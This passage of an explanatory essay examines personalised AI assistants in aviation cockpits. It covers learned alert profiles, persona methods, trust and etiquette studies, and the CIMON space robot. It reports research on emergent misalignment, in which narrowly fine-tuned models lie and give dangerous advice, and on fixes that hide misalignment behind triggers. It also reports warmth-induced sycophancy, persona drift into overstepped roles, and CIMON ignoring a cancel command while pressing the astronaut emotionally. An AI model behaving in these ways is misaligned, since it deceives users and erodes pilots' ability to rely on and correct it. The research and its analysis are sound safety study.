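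The absolute gap is larger where faults are common. If 10% of GPS readings are faulty between tall buildings, the chance that a reading is faulty when the assistant stays silent is about 0.55% with the standard version and 6.25% with the captain's profile. The first officer's mistake therefore matters more when the crew most needs a second check.

The captain may also not realise that more than half of all faults now pass without a warning, even if they remember dismissing a few warnings. Every warning in this example was correct, so each one they dismissed was about a real fault.

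Conventional automation can also hide problems. AVweb's *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* reports a US safety committee's warning that pilots may not notice ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor while an autopilot holds heading or altitude. Pilots can learn this about autopilots in general, but to interpret a personalised assistant's silence, they need to know about the profile it uses for a particular person.

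### New crews, new aircraft and the wrong profile

On a long flight, a relief captain may take over partway. If the assistant switches to the relief captain's profile, its thresholds change mid-flight. A fuel imbalance that was too small to trigger a notice under the first captain's profile may trigger one under the second's. The relief captain would naturally think the imbalance had just begun, when it might have been there for an hour. If the assistant keeps the first captain's profile, the relief captain has to work with a colleague's preferences.

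The settings in a profile can also mean something different when a pilot changes aircraft. A 300-kilogram fuel imbalance between the wing tanks may matter more in a small jet than in a large one, so a threshold learned in one may be wrong in the other. Woods and Sarter found modes that did the same job but had different names on different flight decks, and the names of settings could easily differ in the same way between assistants from different makers.

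Someone may also load the wrong profile, for example by picking a similar name from a list or failing to clear the previous crew's. The pilot would probably notice an unfamiliar screen layout. But if two captains use the same layout and differ only in which warnings they receive, the assistant will look normal until one of them needs a warning that the other had dismissed.

Training can also fail to match how a personalised assistant behaves. Even for shared automation, training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught certain basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. Airlines differed over which modes were basic. Even the simple sensor-alert agent learns six yes-or-no preferences, which allow 64 patterns of warnings, and an instructor can't rehearse them all.

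If the simulator uses the standard version of the assistant, pilots will practise with one that behaves differently from the one they fly with. If it loads their personal profiles, the assistant will be familiar, but two trainees may receive different warnings in the same exercise. The airline then loses some of the uniformity that automation was meant to bring. Wiener listed smaller differences in performance between individuals as one of automation's advantages.

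### Limits on personalisation, and their costs

Fixed safety limits protect against drift and the wrong profile because no profile can change the behaviour they cover. Suppose 30 of the 100 faults in the example are severe, and the assistant can detect all 30 and must always warn about them. The captain's profile might still produce only 40 warnings, but 30 would be about severe faults, and the 60 faults without a warning would all be moderate. If the assistant gave no warning, the first officer could then rule out a severe fault, but not a moderate one.

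The drawback is that pilots keep receiving some warnings they don't want. Designers must also set the boundary correctly for each phase of flight. The 777 at San Francisco had a low-speed alert designed to prevent a stall in cruise. The NTSB concluded that such an alert may be ineffective on approach, where the aircraft is low and the engines need time to respond.

An assistant that learns only between flights can't change its rules while the crew is relying on them. It also can't adapt to each correction as the pilot makes it, which should slow the loop in which pilot and assistant keep adjusting to each other. However, most of the benefit of adapting may come from immediate corrections, as it did in the cruise control study by Zhao and colleagues. One compromise is to let a pilot override a behaviour during a flight and have the assistant discard the override at landing unless the pilot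 chooses to keep it.

If the assistant had asked before making the change, the captain on Thursday would have known that the GPS warning was about to disappear. Asking would also reveal habits before the pilot and assistant started correcting for each other. But each question takes time, and Woods and Sarter's list of complaints includes "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Asking after landing would avoid the busiest moments, though a captain at the end of a long day might approve ten changes without reading them. An assistant that asked about only one or two changes at a time would learn more slowly but probably get more careful answers.

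Showing what the assistant has learned helps with drift, the wrong profile and the first officer's misreading of silence. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that emphasise changes, show what should happen next and let pilots spot something unusual at a glance. For a profile, this could mean a short list of changes since the pilot's last flight, with the owner's name always in view. A full list of preferences would meet none of these aims and would add to the data on the screen. Woods and Sarter warn that a separate indication for every problem makes it harder for crews to pick out what matters.

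The display also has to be easy to read. Ganeriwala and colleagues designed their bar with two colours, but in their results they describe three: green for no alert, white for a level 1 alert and red for a level 2 alert. A pilot who had learned one scheme could misread the other.

A shared default gives crews and instructors one version of the assistant that everybody knows. A pilot who suspects the wrong profile is loaded, or who takes over in mid-flight, could return to that version with a one-step reset. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off", and a reset would be less drastic than turning the assistant off. But a reset changes many behaviours at once, so it could itself cause a surprise in an emergency. A pilot who hadn't used the default for a year might also find it unfamiliar. Airlines would have to make pilots practise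 with it regularly, which would reduce the time they spend with the assistant they prefer.

A two-pilot crew also needs a rule for whose profile the assistant follows. Using the captain's would keep the assistant consistent throughout the flight unless the captain changed, but either pilot may be the one flying, so first officers would do much of their work with someone else's preferences. Using the profile of whoever is flying would be fairer, but the assistant would then change whenever the pilots swapped roles, including when a captain took control in an emergency. Averaging the two profiles would make the assistant behave in a way that neither pilot knew.

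A safer rule would be to limit personal preferences to each pilot's own display and apply the more cautious profile to anything both pilots rely on. The assistant would warn if either pilot's profile was set to warn, and act without being asked only if both were set to permit it. In the example, with the first officer still on the standard version, the assistant would warn of at least 95% of faults. When it stayed silent, the first officer would estimate the chance of a fault correctly or slightly too high. The captain would have to tolerate unwanted warnings, and the assistant would need to avoid learning from the captain's dismissals of warnings triggered only by the first officer's profile.

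After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to tell 777 crews to turn off both flight directors after disconnecting the autopilot on a visual approach, if they weren't following the guidance. This rule would replace the informal practice with one combination of settings that both pilots could check. Such a rule is harder to write for two pilot profiles that keep changing than for two switches.

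### What researchers have tested

Few of these remedies have direct evidence behind them, and there seem to be no published experiments on several of them. The closest tests are:

| Remedy | Closest test | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety limits | Sensor-alert agent; personalised cruise control | A scripted pilot; five drivers |
| Learning only between flights | None known | |
| Asking before a change | Rules for changes agreed beforehand in the Cognitive Cockpit | One test pilot |
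| Showing what was learned | Sensor-alert display; buttons showing inferred tasks in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | A scripted pilot; four helicopter crews |
| Common default with a reset | None known | |
| One rule for whose profile governs | None known | |

Simulations with a scripted pilot can show whether the software keeps to its limits, but not whether a real pilot would misread a coloured bar or forget what it showed on the last flight. The helicopter crews' buttons displayed the software's estimate of the current task, not lasting preferences, and the crews' opinions don't measure how well they could predict the software.

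Researchers could test predictability directly by letting an assistant adapt to pilots over several simulator flights, then pausing the next flight just before a decision and asking both crew members what the assistant will do. Comparing their answers with what it does would show how well the profile's owner and the other pilot can each predict it. Repeating the test with and without a list of recent changes would show whether the list helps either of them.

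## How is an AI assistant given a personality, and can it change more than tone?

A first officer could probably work with an assistant that spoke gently to one captain and bluntly to the next, as long as both captains got the same warnings and advice. Whether an assistant can change only its manner depends on how developers build that manner into the software. Most conversational assistants now use language models, which produce manner and content together.

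A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and it can continue the words of almost any character. Developers then train it to predict what one character, a helpful assistant, would say. It therefore has a personality before an aircraft maker adapts it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models behaving normally with their activity while they acted out various traits. Gemma's normal activity was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and meticulous, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic.

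### Four ways to change the manner

The simplest method is to write a persona into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends to the model before the user's message. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes a prompt for the model to talk like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". A cockpit prompt might instead specify short sentences with the numbers first.

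A written persona doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can read the persona, but reading it doesn't show how the model will respond to it. The persona also has to stay in the system-level instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies a failure in which a persona dropped out of those instructions but remained in the conversation. Developers train models to treat the two differently, so finding the persona somewhere in an assistant's log wouldn't prove that it was still in force.

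Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on example conversations in the desired style, until similar answers become more likely. The new style lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. Developers can't identify the style by inspecting the weights, so they have to test the model for it.

An assistant can also develop a way of interacting with a user through memory. The software saves notes from past conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input next time. SayIntentions.AI sells copilots as entertainment software for home flight simulators, not for real aircraft. Users can choose a copilot's personality, from calm and professional to casual and fun, and the company says the copilots can remember a user's preferences, usual aircraft, friends' names and inside jokes.

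According to the company, each of these copilots has its own memory, so switching from the casual one to the professional one changes the memory as well as the tone. The copilots can also run checklists and handle the radio. Misremembering a joke does no harm in a game, but if a real captain joked that nobody needs the descent checklist, a poorly designed memory system could save this as a preference. An aircraft assistant would need to store working preferences separately from small talk.

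The fourth method adjusts the model while it is producing an answer. At each step, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic researchers published a way to find the pattern that goes with a trait, which they called a persona vector, in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Software collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

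Persona vector = average activations with the trait - average activations without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Engineers can also use the vector to measure how strongly the trait is present at any moment. They know the exact size of each adjustment, but they still have to test how it changes the answers. For instance, when Lu and colleagues pushed models far from their usual assistant persona, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

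| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written persona | Text sent to the model | While the software keeps sending it | The words, but not their effect |
| Further training | The model's weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Only the behaviour, through tests |
| Memory | Notes added to the model's input | Until someone deletes the notes | The notes, if the software shows them |
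| Persona vector | Activations during each answer | While the software applies it | The size of the adjustment, but not its effect |

### Warmer models made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a change of manner affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

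The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four:

| Questions about | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. All of these averages are below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

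Pilots are more likely to tell an assistant that a situation is serious than that they are sad. Statements about how much was at stake did not narrow the gap between the warm models and the originals, which stayed at 7.4 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, which suggests that warmth, not fine-tuning itself, raised the warm models' error rates. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects.

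The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. A developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. The training style was much warmer than an airline would want, and none of the questions were about flying, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a cockpit.

### Was warmth to blame?

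Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that fine-tuning itself, rather than the warm tone, caused most of the loss of accuracy. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, with one version of each model trained on the original answers and another on warm rewrites. The version trained on the original answers often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm one. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original answers but was 41% after the warm training.

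This result is hard to reconcile with the cold models in the earlier study, which were also trained on ordinary conversations but lost little accuracy. Those models were larger and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. The tests also differed, as Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for open answers and found little harm on a multiple-choice test. Both teams asked the general-knowledge questions in open form, and on these the warm training reduced accuracy more than the plain training did in two of Shi and colleagues' three models.

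Warmth itself therefore probably reduces accuracy to some extent, at least in open-ended answers, and poorly matched training data can reduce it whatever the tone. An airline that fine-tuned a model to be brief would need to test its accuracy as carefully as one that fine-tuned a model to be friendly.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task. They trained models to be direct about mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional about medicine and safety, and warm only when giving emotional support. This raised Qwen's score on an honesty test from 0.31 to 0.51, while training it to be warm on every task lowered the score to 0.22. But matching tone to task also cut Llama's coding score from 0.43 to 0.32. A cockpit assistant could apply this approach by letting pilots choose how it chats in cruise but giving everyone the same wording for warnings.

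The same written persona can also affect two models in opposite ways. A prompt to be constantly warm lowered GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long instructions also helped it reason. If a maker replaced the model behind a cockpit persona, the old test results would no longer apply.

### Narrow training with broad effects

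In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more extreme side effect of fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training changes the character the model plays, from a helpful assistant into a malicious one.

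The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs that showed it, they could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

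Other researchers have questioned how well these experiments measure misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little extra training could repair a misaligned model, but most of this improvement vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. An aircraft maker would want to know whether a model had become deceptive or merely rude, and couldn't tell from an overall score alone.

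The proposed fixes have limits too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The model seems to associate the bad behaviour with that instruction, which developers leave out when they deploy it. This greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a similar idea earlier in training, and in one case cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 41% to 17%.

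Dubiński and colleagues showed that some fixes can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They also trained models on insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations, and these models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding task.

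These results don't mean that a friendly copilot will turn malicious, since no airline would knowingly train an assistant on sabotage. However, *Inoculation Prompting* also reports emergent misalignment after training on harmless but unpopular aesthetic tastes. There seem to be no experiments on whether training on a captain's unusual but safe habits could have a similar effect. A maker that fine-tuned an assistant on such habits would need to test it on unrelated subjects and on situations that closely resembled the training examples.

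### Does the manner last through a long flight?

A model's manner can also shift during a conversation, a change researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older Llama model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu and colleagues measured how far three models' activations moved from the usual assistant persona during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message strongly predicted where the model's activations would be next. A cockpit assistant might therefore stay close to its persona while answering checklist questions but drift if a captain talked to it about a divorce.

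The same team also found a way to limit drift. The software measures how strongly the assistant persona is present in the model's activations and, if the value is below a set minimum, raises it to that minimum. For example, if the minimum is 5 and the current value is 3, it adds 2. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to provoke them, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The method requires access to the activations, which an aircraft maker may not have if it uses another company's model.

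In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in much longer working sessions. They copied the state of real programming sessions at various points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that would normally deny having preferences might answer "Python". They compared these answers with ones given after meaningless text of the same length, so that length alone couldn't explain the difference.

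In one representative session, Ding and colleagues found that 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Drift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Lu and colleagues had seen little drift in coding conversations, but they measured activations over a few turns, while Ding and colleagues scored answers to personal questions after long sessions.

The drifted models didn't get worse at the programming task, but in ordinary chat they wrote longer answers and more often ignored formatting instructions, which would matter if a pilot had asked for one short sentence. Briefly reminding the models of the intended manner, with an example, largely restored it. An aircraft assistant could get such a reminder at the start of each phase of flight.

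*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) distinguishes drift in voice from drift in role. An assistant that turns chatty on its fourth flight with a pilot has drifted in voice, while one that should only explain medical information but begins to give advice has drifted in role. A cockpit assistant would drift in role if it was supposed to list diversion airports but started telling the captain which one to choose. It would then exceed a limit the captain thought was fixed, even if its tone stayed the same.

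### What personality questionnaires can't show

A maker might check an assistant's personality with a questionnaire like those psychologists use for people. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) used one to study 275 written personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Thirteen small models rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described each persona. The study then measured how often each model agreed with users' opinions while playing each persona.

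In nine of the models, personas with higher agreeableness scores agreed with users more often. Yet most models agreed with users less often when playing a persona than when not. Llama 3.1, for example, agreed with 36% of opinions by default but 5% on average when playing a persona. Giving a model a persona can therefore change its answers a great deal, whatever the persona's traits.

Questionnaire scores can be badly misleading. The smallest model agreed with every opinion whatever persona it was playing, but its average agreeableness score was only 0.54 out of 1. Half of the statements describe agreeable people and half describe disagreeable ones, so a model that accepts every statement scores 0.5. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work that found that models tend to agree with questionnaire statements and questioned whether such tests measure the same thing in models as in people. A better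 test for a cockpit assistant would be to give it a wrong fuel figure and record whether it objects.

### Keeping the decision separate from the words

In LeRAAT, the simulator assistant that ranked airports after a fuel leak, one language model both assessed the problem and wrote the advice. Changing that model's personality could therefore also change the ranking. Designers could instead have a separate module with fixed rules make the decision and use the language model only to put the result into words. Making the language model friendlier would then not affect the decision.

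The wording could still cause trouble. In an invented example, the module calculates that an aircraft will land at Denver with 1,450 kilograms of fuel, 150 below the minimum, and that the crew has 12 minutes to decide whether to divert. It sends these figures to the language model, marked as a warning.

| What the pilot hears | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "Fuel warning. Landing at Denver with 1,450 kilograms, 150 below minimum. Decide on diversion within 12 minutes." | Nothing |
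| "Fuel warning. Landing at Denver with 1,450 kilograms. Decide on diversion within 12 minutes." | The shortfall |
| "Fuel is a little tight for Denver, so let's think about other options soon." | Every number and the word "warning" |
| "Nice flying so far. We'll land at Denver with 1,450 kilograms, just under minimum, so let's keep an eye on it." | The size of the shortfall, the deadline and the need to decide |

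The module's decision was the same each time. The last version may be the most dangerous because it includes an exact figure and sounds complete, but presents an urgent decision as something to watch.

A simple program that checks whether every number from the module appears in the sentence would reject all three faulty versions. But it would accept "150 above minimum", which contains the right number and reverses the meaning. Spot checks by people wouldn't be enough either. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of GPT-4o's warm rewrites with the originals, which is reasonable for training data. But if someone checked 50 rewritten warnings and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

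Warnings would be safer if people wrote the sentences in advance and the software filled in the numbers. With three manners of speaking and 200 warnings, reviewers would have 600 sentences to read, which is manageable. The language model could still handle routine conversation, where a dropped detail matters less.

Separating the two jobs becomes harder when the pilot asks a question. If the captain replies, "Can we make it if we slow down?", a language model that answers from its own knowledge is once again making the decision. To keep the jobs separate, it would have to pass the question to the module and tell the captain when the module can't calculate an answer. The assistant would then be less helpful in situations its designers hadn't foreseen, which is where a single flexible model is most useful. There seem to be no published cockpit experiments comparing the two designs.

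## How does an assistant's manner affect a pilot's trust?

An assistant's manner can change how readily a pilot follows its decisions, even when the decisions themselves stay the same. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. This attitude differs from reliance, which is what people do. For example, a pilot might trust an assistant but be too busy to switch it on.

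### Performance, process and purpose

People can base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. A pilot who has compared fifty of an assistant's fuel forecasts with the gauges has evidence of its performance. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and corresponds to goodwill between people. Software has no goodwill, but it reflects its designers' intentions, and Lee and See note that people may attribute motives to it, especially when it talks.

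An assistant's manner probably affects trust mainly through the pilot's impression of its purpose, because a friendly voice contains no information about accuracy or method. This is an inference, and Lee and See explain the effect differently. They suggest that manners affect trust partly through feeling, since rudeness annoys people and annoyance lowers trust. Manners also work by association, because people expect a system that behaves like a member of a trusted group to perform like one. An assistant that used an experienced first officer's clipped phrases might therefore lead a captain to expect the same quality of judgement.

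A single persona could also hide differences in performance that a pilot needs to notice. An assistant may be excellent at reading out weather reports but mediocre at predicting fuel use. Lee and See call trust "functionally specific" when it follows such differences. Using the same confident voice for every function might encourage the pilot to trust the assistant as a whole.

Matching the wording to the pilot's personality has a similar problem. Lee and See cite research in which dominant people preferred software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A maker could offer both styles as a setting, but "definitely" and "perhaps" also indicate how sure the assistant is. If it is 70% confident in a diversion, "definitely" overstates its confidence, and "perhaps" may make sound advice seem doubtful.

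### The etiquette experiment

Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested the effect of an automated aid's manners in 2004. Their 16 participants included general aviation pilots and non-pilots. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand. The aid monitored the engines and, when something seemed wrong, displayed text advising them which readings to check. It gave correct advice on either six or eight of every ten malfunctions.

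The aid's manner consisted entirely of when it gave its advice:

| Situation | Courteous version | Rude version |
|---|---|---|
| New advice is ready | Gives five seconds' notice | Appears without notice |
| The participant is already making the check | Stays silent | Gives the advice anyway |
| The participant hasn't finished a check | Waits | Urges the next one |

Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable (p < 0.01) and when it was more courteous (p < 0.05). They did almost as well with courteous advice that was right 60% of the time as with rude advice that was right 80% of the time. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern.

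This is the basis for the claim that good manners can make up for lower reliability. The two middle results did not differ significantly, but with 16 participants a sizeable difference could easily go undetected. Guyton (2021) also warns in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* that the sample was too small to generalise from. The aid that was both reliable and courteous had the best results, so good manners would not excuse a maker for poor advice.

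It is also unclear how much of the effect came from perceived rudeness, because interrupting a diagnosis would disrupt it even if nobody took offence. Parasuraman and Miller tested this by giving four more people general reminders to look at the engines, with or without regard for what they were doing. The timing made no significant difference. This suggested that the problem was nagging people about the task in hand, but four people are too few to settle the question.

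The trust ratings are the worrying part. Courteous advice was wrong just as often as rude advice, but participants trusted it more. An invented example shows what this could cost. Suppose a pilot checks some of an assistant's recommendations, catches every error among those and follows the rest:

Share of recommendations that are wrong and followed = (1 - reliability) × (1 - share checked)

If the assistant is 80% reliable and the pilot checks half of its advice, 10 of every 100 recommendations will be wrong and go unchecked. If a pleasant manner leads the pilot to check only a quarter, that number rises to 15. The assistant would have to be about 87% reliable to bring it back to 10.

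Trust can rise in other ways without greater reliability. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, until they heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were. With language models, trust could even rise while reliability falls, since the training that made models warmer in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues also made them less accurate.

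### A rude aid that people relied on more

Guyton repeated the etiquette experiment with a larger group and a less critical task. His 208 participants, all undergraduates, took part online from home. Some dispatched taxis and others selected targets on a simulated battlefield, with either a courteous or a rude aid. Every participant used both an aid that only analysed information and one that recommended a decision, each at 60% and 80% reliability.

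In some conditions, people performed better with a rude aid than with a polite one, contrary to Guyton's prediction. According to the project's published paper, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), the rude aid made people rely on it more. This improved their performance when the aid recommended decisions and was right 80% of the time. The rude aid also increased their workload and reduced their self-confidence.

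These results don't fit a simple chain in which courtesy leads to trust and trust leads to reliance. Self-confidence, which Lee and See say also affects reliance, may explain why. A brusque aid may make people doubt themselves and follow its advice even if they don't like it. In the thesis, one of the "trust" questions that favoured the courteous aid was actually about how confident participants were that they could manage without it.

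Guyton's thesis also relates the taxi results to the Yerkes-Dodson curve, the idea that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Rudeness may have made students more alert if they found dispatching taxis dull. A captain dealing with an engine failure is already alert, so rudeness might only add to the workload.

Both studies leave the effect on professional pilots uncertain. Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A blunt assistant may therefore be less likely to put pilots off, but any manner that discourages checking may be riskier for them.

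### Human-likeness and trust after an error

In some experiments described by Lee and See, people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. If an assistant that seems more like a human colleague reduces this reluctance, pilots might make better use of sound advice.

People think differently about responsibility when they believe they are working with another person. In one experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to a colleague, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in every case. When participants believed in the colleague, their willingness to hand over control depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they themselves seemed to others. When they knew the controller was automatic, it depended more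 on how much they trusted the controller. One explanation is that people see responsibility as shared with a colleague but not with a machine. A cockpit assistant that seemed like a colleague might therefore lead a pilot to feel that responsibility is shared, even though the pilot is still fully responsible for the flight.

Human-likeness could also affect how quickly trust falls after a mistake. Between people, trust based on an understanding of the other person's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If a pleasant manner creates a similar impression of good intentions, a pilot may be slower to lose trust in an assistant that makes an error.

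Whether a pilot should keep trusting the assistant after an error depends on how strongly the error suggests a fault. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a fault, and that it is right 60% of the time if it does and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After one wrong answer, the pilot's estimate of the chance of a fault should rise to 47%. After two in a row, assuming the errors are independent, it should rise to 88%. Continuing to trust the assistant after one error might be reasonable, but after two the pilot should expect more errors.

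An apology doesn't change these figures, because a faulty assistant can apologise as well as a working one. An explanation could change them by showing the pilot which advice to check. If the assistant explained that it had recommended a closed runway because it had no closure notices, the pilot could still rely on its weather reports, so trust should recover for some tasks and stay low for others.

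### CIMON on the space station

In 2018, an assistant with a designed personality joined an operational crew of astronauts. Airbus built the assistant, a floating robot called CIMON that was the size of a medicine ball, for the German Aerospace Center. CIMON used IBM's Watson software to understand and produce speech. It had a cartoon face on a screen and could read out instructions while an astronaut worked with both hands. Fortune (2018) reported the hope that treating it as a colleague would reduce astronauts' stress and make them more efficient.

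The developers had to choose a personality for the robot. An early version could reply to "How are you?" with "I'm sick of you. Just kidding," according to The New Daily's *It's not so lonely out in space with a chatty robot* (2019). Sophie Richter-Mendau, a psychology student, gave it a more consistent character, serious during work and friendly in free time, based on ISTJ, the introverted, sensing, thinking and judging type in the popular Myers-Briggs personality scheme.

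Engineers also tailored CIMON to one person, the German astronaut Alexander Gerst. Quartz's *There’s an AI robot sulking in the international space station* reports that they trained it on his face and voice, let him help design its face and taught it his favourite song. IndustryWeek's *Space Station Gets What We All Need* explains that CIMON could read a person's expressions and adopt a more sombre manner if they seemed sad, but that Gerst turned this option down.

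Gerst tried CIMON for about 90 minutes on 15 November 2018. It found his face, displayed instructions for a crystal experiment and took photographs. It also played his favourite song, "The Man-Machine" by Kraftwerk, and he asked it to stop after 46 seconds.

*CIMON the European space robot cops an attitude in first test run* (Johnson, 2018) describes how CIMON acknowledged Gerst's command to cancel the music but kept talking about music. When he repeated the command, it announced that more favourite hits were coming. It drifted back to a position he hadn't chosen, then told him to be nice and asked, "Don't you like it here with me?" Gerst told a colleague that CIMON was a little sensitive that day, and called the session a great demonstration.

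Neither press report gives a technical cause, but the robot's design suggests one. DLR's *World premiere* (2018) explains that Watson converted speech to text, identified the speaker's intent and returned a reply. An error in either of the first two steps could have caused "cancel music" to be treated as a request for music. The robot couldn't learn by itself, so it hadn't learned its complaints from Gerst. Its programmers had probably written them for another kind of conversation.

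Johnson called the robot petulant and stubborn, and Quartz wrote that it sulked. Both descriptions made a probable speech-recognition error seem deliberate. The robot asked Gerst whether he liked being there, when a plain message that the command had failed would have helped him understand the fault. Lee and See cite research on managers in which trust suffered particularly when actions didn't match stated intentions. An assistant that claims to be a friend while ignoring a command creates the same mismatch.

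The session involved one astronaut and no urgent task, and the published accounts contain no measurements of his trust or stress, so it can't show whether CIMON's personality helped or harmed his work. It also doesn't show how a modern language model would fail, because such a model composes its replies and might have handled "cancel music" easily.

The official account also shows why favourable reports of demonstrations need checking. The day after the session, DLR quoted a project manager as saying the voice communication had "worked perfectly", but the video the European Space Agency released about two weeks later shows the misunderstandings.

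The developers responded by making the next version, CIMON-2, more emotional. Foley (2019), in *AI-Powered Astronaut Assistant Returns to Space with “Emotional Intelligence”*, reports that they wanted it to become "an empathetic companion". Its software detected emotion in language so that it might encourage an astronaut who was struggling.

Yet much of the help CIMON's makers hoped to give astronauts didn't require a companion. In IBM's *CIMON, the AI-powered robot, launches a new era in space travel*, Airbus's project manager describes crews who switch quickly between tasks and later have to resume unfinished ones. An assistant could answer by voice and remember where an astronaut had stopped without having a face or claiming to like anyone.

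### Courtesy and simulated friendship

Pilots interviewed for *What do pilots think of having more AI in the cockpit?* (Sear, Mattioli and colleagues, 2021) thought that a voice assistant could reduce their workload, particularly when flying alone, but worried that it might distract them at a crucial moment. Human copilots use subtle emotional cues to judge when to speak and when to be quiet, and the pilots wondered whether software could do the same.

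Clear, courteous and consistent speech could help a pilot under stress. If an assistant always uses the same words for the same warning, a busy pilot has less to interpret. If it waits for the pilot to finish a check, it is less likely to make them lose their place. Guyton points out that good etiquette means doing what suits the situation, which isn't always what sounds polite. Giving five seconds' notice before a message is considerate if an engine is slowly warming, but dangerous if there is high ground ahead.

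Simulated friendship is different because the assistant is making claims about the relationship instead of the flight. Telling a captain "I'm always on your side" gives them no reason to believe the next fuel figure, and it may not be true. The pilots in the interviews also asked who would have access to the assistant's conversation logs, and whether it might become a form of workplace surveillance. Pilots need to know where the recordings go to judge whether an assistant serves their interests, and a warm voice could make them less likely to ask.

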